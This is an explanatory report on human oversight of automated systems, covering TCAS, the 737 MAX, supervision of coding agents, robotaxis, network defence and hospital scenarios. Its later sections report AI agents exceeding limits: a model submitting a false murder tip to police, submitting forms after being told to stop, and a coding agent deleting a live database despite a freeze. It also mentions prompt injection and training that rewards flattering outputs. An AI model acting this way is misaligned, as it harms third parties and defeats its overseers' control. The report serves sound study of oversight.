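The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The cockpit transcript in the BFU appendices shows that one pilot in the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and he did not know he was contradicting TCAS because his screen did not show its instructions.

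The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, and the investigators thought a pilot could reasonably take this to mean that the controller's instructions had priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found international rules ambiguous, and that their widest criticism was of Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller.

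In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules so that an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, takes precedence over a controller's. Japan had already asked for this change in its report on a 2001 near-miss between two Japanese airliners, published eleven days after the 2002 Überlingen collision.

Giving TCAS priority over the controller makes sense even if the controller has a better overall picture of the traffic. At Überlingen, the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Tupolev had descended as the controller wanted and the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A fixed order of priority prevents that conflict. TCAS is the better choice to put first because the units on the two aircraft coordinate directly,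 while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn and may not know what either is doing.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. On two flights, that sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after about 12 minutes, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 after about six.

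MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. The crew could therefore face repeated activations for as long as the sensor was wrong.

Boeing's safety case for MCAS assumed that the crew would take what the NTSB called "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions" (quoted in Air101, 2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that the assumed response time was four seconds, and that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moves the tail by about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes its full 2.5-degree movement within ten.

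Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond, but under conditions that were too easy. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, that fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The crews had to pick out one problem from several, and some of the alarms were false. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator expected. The regulator was also partly responsible, because its guidance let manufacturers make such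 assumptions without clear instructions on how to allow for several alerts at once.

The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots flying the same aircraft had the same trouble. They landed safely after cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail, as a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had suggested. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had rejected an indicator light for it. The safety case depended on almost every crew finding the right response within seconds, without knowing that the system existed.

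The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. An FAA official told Congress that it also acts only once unless the problem has completely cleared. If each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, MCAS with one sensor would wrongly activate that often. With two sensors that fail independently, both would be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion, but MCAS would be unavailable on about one flight in 50,000. That is acceptable only if the crew can fly safely without it. The gain would be smaller if one cause, such as ice or a maintenance error, could affect both sensors.

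### When a machine can safely act alone

MCAS had about as narrow a task as Auto GCAS, so a narrow task is not enough to make a system safe. The consequences of the system's errors seem to matter more.

| System | Effect of a wrong activation | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds of unwanted climb | Override it |
| Automatic braking | Sudden slowing, with a risk of being hit from behind | Usually, press the accelerator |
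| TCAS | The aircraft leaves its assigned height | Decline to follow the instruction |
| Original MCAS | The nose goes down repeatedly near the ground | Correct it each time, or find and use the cut-off switches |

Automatic braking has less reliable sensing than an aircraft needs, but a false activation usually ends quickly and seldom causes a crash. A bad sensor is known to have triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of those flights crashed. Engineers can therefore accept more false activations where each does little harm, but they need much better sensing where the machine can keep repeating a dangerous action. For the same reason, an action envelope should limit how often a machine may act as well as what it may do.

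A person's need to understand the machine also depends on how its action ends. An F-16 pilot can work out why the aircraft pulled up after it is safely climbing. The 737 MAX crews had to understand MCAS while it was still acting, because they were its only protection against a bad sensor. Boeing had automated the action but left people to diagnose the problem in less time than one of its own test pilots had needed. The Tupolev's crew understood the TCAS instruction but still needed a rule about whether to follow it or the controller.

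Four systems with known outcomes cannot prove that each of these conditions is necessary. The evidence for the successes also comes partly from organisations with an interest in them. Lockheed Martin sells Auto GCAS, and AFRL helped to develop it. Carmakers supplied the equipment records for PARTS, but police supplied the crash reports, which makes that evidence harder to bias. The record is weakest on needless activations, because most leave no wreckage or police report. In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks carmakers and the public for data on how often cars brake needlessly and what harm this causes.

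## Logs and reports from people supervising AI agents and vehicles

Automatic braking controls a car for a second or two, but an AI agent may work for most of an hour while its user does something else, and a robotaxi company's remote staff look after many cars at once. These supervisors cannot follow everything the machines do, so they have to choose when to look. Companies log many of those choices, but they decide which data to publish, and the logs record what people clicked but not what they understood.

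### When users of a coding agent step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users could answer the agent's permission prompts or have everything approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

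Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. In early autumn, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January the same share lasted more than 45 minutes.

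Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the same figures could come from people who have stopped paying close attention and interrupt mainly when the agent annoys them.

Experienced users could interrupt more often without paying more attention. A new user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt instead of interrupting. If a turn contains two prompts and the new user refuses 3 per cent of prompts, refusals stop about 6 per cent of turns. If the new user also interrupts 5 per cent of turns, the total is about 11 per cent, more than the 9 per cent stopped by an experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9 per cent of turns. Longer turns also raise the interruption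 rate, because they give the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns lasted about 1.8 times as long, that alone would raise the rate from 5 to 9 per cent.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and the user had already received enough help in 7 per cent.

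The comparison between new and experienced users also mixes different people, since heavy users probably differed from occasional users from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

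Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so this is some evidence against fading attention as the reason for the drop. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that both it and the employee missed would have counted as a success.

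### When the agent asks

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

When an agent asks a question, the user does not have to notice the right moment to step in. This helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so an agent that confidently misreads an instruction will not ask about it. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

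Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found less human involvement where the work was harder to follow. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so these figures are upper bounds. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 per cent, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

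In February, automatic approval generally meant that nothing checked an action before it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* has since introduced a mode in which the company's classifier checks actions first, so newer approval figures will not be directly comparable with the old ones. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A user watching for clumsy mistakes may not recognise an action that an attacker has designed to look routine.

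### Telling good aim from fading attention

Suppose two people each supervise 1,000 AI agent turns, 50 of which contain serious errors, and each person interrupts 90 turns. The first interrupts 40 of the 50 turns with serious errors. The second interrupts 10 of them and 80 good turns, mostly out of impatience. Both have an interruption rate of 9 per cent, but the first catches 80 per cent of the serious errors and the second catches 20 per cent.

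To tell these explanations apart, we need to know which turns went wrong. The most direct way is to plant harmless errors and record which ones people catch, as airport security services do by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage. The experiment on permission prompts used this method for approvals, but it did not test people who let an agent run and watch it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest several other measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation as the same people gain experience on tasks of similar difficulty.

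| Measure | Better-aimed supervision | Fading attention |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Time from an error to the interruption | Steady or shorter | Longer |
| Reading time before accepting a change | Longer for complex or risky changes | Much the same for all changes |
| Requests for more information | More frequent when the stakes rise | Rare even when the stakes rise |

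Planted errors are the strongest test. Reading time is ambiguous, because an expert can review familiar code quickly and still understand it, and someone who knows that the company counts their reading time can leave the window open without reading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these measures are workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse them to judge performance.

### Does supervision wear skills away?

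Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work to agents lose the critical thinking and expertise they need to check it. This goes further than saying that attention lapses, and it extends Bainbridge's argument about practice from plant operators to anyone who uses an AI agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve anything that reads fluently, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, and they cite research in which people preferred and trusted flattering models, but they cite no case in which researchers observed the whole loop.

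The best evidence cited for skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and missed growths can become cancer. But the study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so differences in workload or in which patients had AI-assisted examinations could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to help.

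Another study (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. Those with the chatbot showed weaker connections between brain regions. This would be expected if they were doing less of the writing, and it does not show that they had become worse at writing or checking text.

In a more direct test of oversight in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different levels of automation, then continue without it when it failed. Those who had worked with full automation had poorer situation awareness and were slower to decide. As in the driving simulators, this happened far too quickly for their skills to have faded.

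Mitchell and colleagues also draw on first-hand accounts, including blog posts by programmers who find constant supervision mind-numbing. People with complaints are more likely to write such posts. A study by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu is more useful because it describes how experienced developers check coding agents. Some assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts weaken the case for reviewing plans instead of commands, unless something else checks that the agent keeps to its plan.

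None of this evidence shows that supervising agents for months makes people worse at catching the agents' errors. A good test would measure how many errors people catch, randomly assign them to work with or without agents for six months, and then test everyone again. Some of the work tested would have to be unaided, because otherwise a decline could reflect either lost skill or reliance on help.

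Some of the paper's proposals would be worth trying even if the stronger claim proved wrong. Breaks and shifts help with ordinary fatigue, and planted errors reveal poor checking, whatever its cause. The case for regular unaided practice depends more on the claim about skill, and the practice takes time an employer could otherwise use for supervised work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

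### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the staff advise but do not take control of the car.

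Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed some replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion. In the queueing model, a remote team that is busy two-thirds of the time keeps falling further behind once requests rise by more than half.

Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology and society, noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case, because staff who answer requests in order could tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

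A stationary car is safe for its passengers but may not be safe for people outside it. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that the city had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Waymo said that it paused the service as the outage persisted and officials urged people to stay off the streets. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is safer than stopping at a junction, but a car needs room to reach the kerb, so the order to park works best before traffic comes to a standstill.

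Waymo's account gives no figures for the number of requests, the waiting times or the remote staff on duty. The 7,000 successful crossings are therefore weak evidence about the overload, since there could have been a few dozen long waits or many hundreds. Outsiders also cannot tell whether more staff would have solved the problem at a reasonable cost.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation from remote staff less often. It is giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark signals more decisively, and it describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early days. Reducing the checks is sensible if staff nearly always agreed with the car. If staff often stopped a car from making a mistake, removing the checks would ease congestion but raise the risk of collisions. Waymo could show which is true by publishing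 how often staff overruled a car at a dark signal, and what would have happened if they had not.

An earthquake may be harder for robotaxis to handle than a power outage, because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. The cars would then need more help just as they lost contact with the people who give it. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

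### Defending computer networks

A computer intruder can choose a time when few supervisors are at work, unlike a power cut, which overloads them by accident. Defenders have to repair a newly disclosed flaw before attackers use it. If that fails, they have to isolate the intruder before the attack spreads to other machines.

The first window has shrunk sharply. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, found that about 29 per cent of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 were under attack on or before the day they were published, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Government cyber agencies in the United States, Britain and three allied countries reported that attackers had used most of the flaws they exploited most often in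 2023 before a fix was available. In those cases, even an instant repair after disclosure would have come too late for the first victims.

These figures cover only flaws that someone exploited, a small minority of those disclosed, so the five-day figure does not apply to a typical flaw. An organisation that rushed to repair every flaw would spend most of its effort on ones that nobody attacks, and hurried repairs can break working systems.

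The second window can be even shorter. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, measures how long criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to another. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike has an interest in making attacks seem fast, and it mainly sees attacks on its own customers. But independent researchers, Moore, Paxson and colleagues, found that the Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself between computers, spread much faster. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, although a repair for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. At the initial rate, the number of infected machines would grow more than elevenfold in the 30 seconds an analyst might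 need to read an alert.

Automatic containment can act within that time. In 2003, Twycross and Williamson, researchers at Hewlett-Packard, tested a *virus throttle*, which limits how quickly a computer can contact machines it has not contacted recently. An ordinary computer seldom contacts many new machines in a second, but a worm tries to contact as many as it can. The throttle queues the extra requests, and a rapidly growing queue shows that something is wrong. It took less than a second to stop a real worm, Nimda, from spreading. If the throttle slows an ordinary program by mistake, the delay is usually short. An intruder who contacts one machine a minute would get past it, but people would have more time to respond.

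Evidence from working networks is less clear. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its customers had encountered 2.75 times as many hands-on ransomware attacks as a year earlier, while the share in which attackers encrypted files had fallen by two-thirds over two years. Microsoft attributed part of the fall to software that automatically isolates compromised accounts and devices. Better backups or more unskilled attackers could also have contributed, and the report did not compare similar organisations with and without the software.

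Fast defences can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new attacks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many by hand. A machine can reasonably isolate one laptop without asking, since a mistake would inconvenience only one person, but an action that affects every computer at once needs a trial on a few first, even if that gives attackers a little more time.

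### A false tip found 72 days later

When people can't supervise each action, they often plan to review the logs afterwards. Reviewing logs protects others only if someone reads the relevant entry before the harm occurs.

On 18 July 2026, a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

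Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, so a rule requiring prompt notification would have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, officials did not explain why. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic read its records.

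The limits on the model's actions also had a gap. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Such a list protects only against the dangers its writers thought of. If the instructions had instead listed the permitted actions, the model would have had to stop at any form that nobody had approved.

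But a clearer instruction might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. If that restriction had been in place in July, the tip could not have reached the police, no matter how long the log went unread.

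## Ways to divide decisions between people and machines

Anthropic could disconnect its evaluations from the internet because nobody outside the company relied on them. A hospital that disconnects its network loses access to scans, test results and drug records, so it has to decide more precisely what to stop and who may stop it.

Suppose a hospital's security software detects a radiology computer probing other machines with an administrator's password at 3 a.m. An intruder may be about to encrypt the hospital's files for ransom, or a contractor may be installing an update. The software could isolate the computer at once, but emergency doctors would then have to find another way to view scans. The analyst on call is asleep at home and needs about 20 minutes to wake up, log in and decide what to do. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike.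 If those times follow the same type of distribution as the handling times in the queueing model, an intruder has about an even chance of reaching a second machine before the analyst decides.

### A person approves each act

In the simplest arrangement, the software can recommend isolation but cannot carry it out until the analyst agrees. The moral case for this is strongest where the act would kill someone. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase *meaningful human control* to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set two conditions for it: the system must respond to people's reasons for and against an act, and a person must take responsibility for the process that leads to it. The legal case is that courts can hold people and organisations to account but not software.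 People who expect to answer for a decision also have a reason to take care over it.

A person may also have information the machine lacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. One good decision does not show that people usually do better than machines, and the Vincennes crew misread a correct display.

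Approval protects people only if the approver can do the job. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. The hospital's analyst has the right aims, but may not understand the alert and may be able to act only on a computer the intruder has already left. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that test even a careful approval achieves very little if it comes too late.

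Chiodo and colleagues call a setup *trivial monitoring* when a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, and *involved interaction* when the person's answers shape the result along the way. A prompt that offers only "isolate" or "ignore" is trivial monitoring. The software could instead ask whether a contractor is working tonight and whether doctors can view scans elsewhere, then use the answers to choose a response. But more involvement makes it harder to say afterwards whether the person or the machine was responsible for the outcome.

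Software that only raises alerts also depends on someone reading them. In March 2021 an intruder entered the network of Ireland's health service through one employee's computer. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that antivirus software detected the intruder's tools on that computer on 31 March but did not block them, because staff had set it only to monitor. The attackers encrypted the network on 14 May. The health service had more than six weeks to respond, so there was time for a person to approve a response, but a rule requiring that approval would not have prevented the attack.

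When a person approves a machine's mistake, that person often takes the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Arizona in March 2018 both supports the idea and shows its limits. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the carmaker's automatic braking while its own computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe,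 so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Uber had also chosen to rely on one bored person as the backup. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Human approval makes up for what the machine does not know. It does not fix a lack of time, a confusing situation or a bad interface, so it works only where those problems are mild.

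### Deciding in advance

People can think through some decisions before they become urgent. NASA's flight controllers write *mission rules*, which are agreed responses to listed failures. Less than two weeks before Apollo 11 lifted off in July 1969, trainers simulated a computer alarm that the controllers did not recognise. The guidance officer, Steve Bales, called off the simulated landing. The trainers judged this a mistake, because the computer was still running its essential tasks. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then had the team work out which alarms should stop a landing. When a similar alarm sounded during the real descent, controllers told the crew within about half a minute that they could continue.

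The same officer faced a similar alarm twice, once without a rule and once with one. Two events are weak evidence, but it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out from scratch in half a minute what had taken the team days.

An action envelope applies the same idea to the actions a machine may take without approval. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would include actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time, and have people audit a sample afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to wait for that approval. Last-moment protection such as Auto GCAS works like an envelope with one action.

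Ghanem decides how much freedom to allow by asking five things about an action:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether someone can undo it, and how quickly
- whether the decision window is shorter than a competent review
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker can influence the information behind it.

Under this scheme, software may isolate a working machine without a person's approval only if the organisation has automatic restoration and has tested it. The hospital's analyst is too slow to approve each isolation, so a hospital that has never tested restoration has no fast defence.

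Reasonable limits might let a hospital's software isolate up to five office or radiology computers an hour, for 30 minutes each, but never a ventilator or an infusion pump. If an intruder learns what triggers isolation and makes healthy computers look infected, the hospital loses five of them in an hour rather than five hundred. In a real attack, however, the same limit would prevent the software from isolating a sixth infected computer within the hour.

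Undoing an action is harder in a hospital than in an office. Software can reconnect a computer in seconds, but if the disconnection keeps a doctor from seeing a stroke patient's scan for half an hour, the patient cannot get that time back. So whoever sets the envelope has to understand the work on the wards as well as the network. Still, the ability to undo an action is often a better safeguard than an instruction. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes, and the data was recovered from a stored copy.

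Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, letting the machine act within clear limits and auditing a sample of its actions will catch more errors than having a person approve each one. The article reports no experiment. Anthropic's test of permission prompts is consistent with the prediction, but it compared human approval with an automatic classifier, not with a later audit. An audit also comes after the action, so in medicine it can help only later patients.

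Rules and envelopes fail in cases nobody foresaw. In April 1970, Apollo 13 lost its oxygen supply and most of its power in an explosion. Jack Swigert, one of the astronauts, later said the crew would have called such a failure unrealistic if a trainer had put it in the simulator.

### Buying time

The lunar module kept Apollo 13's crew alive for more than three days while engineers worked out how to bring them home. Designers can deliberately provide time to solve a problem, as exchanges do when they halt trading.

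Nuclear engineers speak of a 30-minute rule. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association asks designers to automate safety functions, or make them work without power or control, so that operators don't have to act in the first 30 minutes after the event that starts an accident. Designers have to justify any exception. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives no number in its design standard, only "a justified period of time". The 30-minute rule doesn't forbid operators from acting sooner, and it covers the accidents that a plant's designers planned for, which leaves out some unlikely combinations of failures.

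That last point matters because early action can do harm, as it did when operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps. The international standard therefore also calls for designs that prevent operators from defeating the protection system but still allow correct actions. However, machines can't always distinguish the two, which is largely why operators are needed.

The case for half an hour rests partly on estimates of how long diagnosis takes. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed a fault at about 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. These figures came mostly from expert judgement and describe a typical case, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island held to a wrong diagnosis for two hours. Some newer designs allow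 much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power.

With a recent copy of patient records on a computer in each ward, hospital staff could work safely for some hours while the network is down. This gives the hospital a safe state, but only a temporary one. Ireland's health service shut down its whole network on the day of the attack. Restoring all its servers took until September, and clinics cannot run on paper for four months without harming patients.

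Staged release gives people time to catch a faulty change by exposing only a few machines to it at first. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had reached only 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before the company withdrew it. But the others would have waited longer for protection against new attacks.

### Simplifying

Designers can also make the situation easier to understand by removing connections or running the system further from its limits. Time pressure matters less if a fault stays small and in one place.

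A network of 1,000 computers in which any machine can contact any other has 499,500 possible connections. If the hospital splits it into ten compartments of 100, only 49,500 remain. An intruder in radiology can then reach only 99 other machines. The analyst has fewer places to look, and the software can cut off one compartment without affecting the rest.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which a self-spreading program encrypted computers around the world, shows what hospitals lose without such divisions. The attack disrupted at least 81 English health trusts, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). It infected and locked computers at 37 of them. The other 44 were disrupted without being infected, for instance because staff shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Those staff had little information and may have been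 right to be careful, but with compartments they could have shut down less.

Wider margins work in a similar way. After the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica began scheduling more power stations that can control voltage. That gives operators more room for error, but customers pay for it even on days when nothing goes wrong.

This is also the main weakness of simplifying. After a year without trouble, a margin looks wasteful. People also tend to restore the connections they need. Emergency doctors, for example, want scans from radiology, and radiologists want records from the wards. If the hospital blocks every official route, staff may carry files on memory sticks, which the security software cannot monitor.

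### Checking what nobody has time to understand

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. The person checking does not need to know how a person or a machine found it.

A *proof checker* does this for mathematics and software. It is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A mathematician can rely on the checker to confirm a proof too long for anyone to read, provided the opening statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating system core that engineers have proved matches its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described and, like any such proof, does not show whether the specification was the right one.

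A specification can be wrong in simple ways. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of patients by urgency, and the checker confirms only that the output is in order. A program that returns an empty list passes. The programmer also needed to require that every patient on the original list appear in the result.

In the hospital, a short program could check each proposed isolation against a map of the network. It would confirm that every ward could still reach patient records and that the target was not on the list of life-support equipment. The check would take a fraction of a second and would not depend on knowing whether there was an intruder. If the map left out an infusion pump installed last month, the check would approve cutting it off.

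Where no exact test exists, one AI model can review another's work, but the two may share blind spots. Ghanem expresses the chance that a flaw gets past both as

escape rate = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to fail on the same tasks as the author. Suppose half of a set of programming tasks are easy. On these the author introduces a flaw 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of flaws. On the hard half, the figures are 18 and 70 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 10 and 40 per cent, suggests that 4 per cent of tasks will end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 6.4 per cent, because the reviewer is weakest where the author makes most mistakes.

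Experiments with AI programmers show the same pattern. In one that Ghanem cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of one program. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. The Pentagon's software rules combine automatic and human checks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, they treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve changes that affect safety or security.

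| Response | Problem it addresses | What the hospital needs before 3 a.m. | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each act | The machine lacks context | An analyst who is awake and free to refuse | Approval comes late or becomes a formality |
| Deciding in advance | Too little time | Tested restoration and a list of permitted actions | A case nobody foresaw |
| Buying time | Too little time | Recent records stored on each ward | People spend the time on a wrong diagnosis |
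| Simplifying | A situation too complex to understand | Separate network compartments | People restore the connections they need |
| Checking results | Too little time to understand an action | An accurate map of the network | The specification is wrong or incomplete |

The hospital can combine these approaches. Compartments and ward records make isolating a computer less harmful, so it is reasonable to put that action in the envelope. The network check can then stop the worst mistakes, and the analyst can spend 20 minutes deciding whether to reconnect the computer. A better display would help with that decision, and an analyst who knows the scans are available elsewhere can take the time to be thorough.

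### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The article does not generally require a person to approve each act, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

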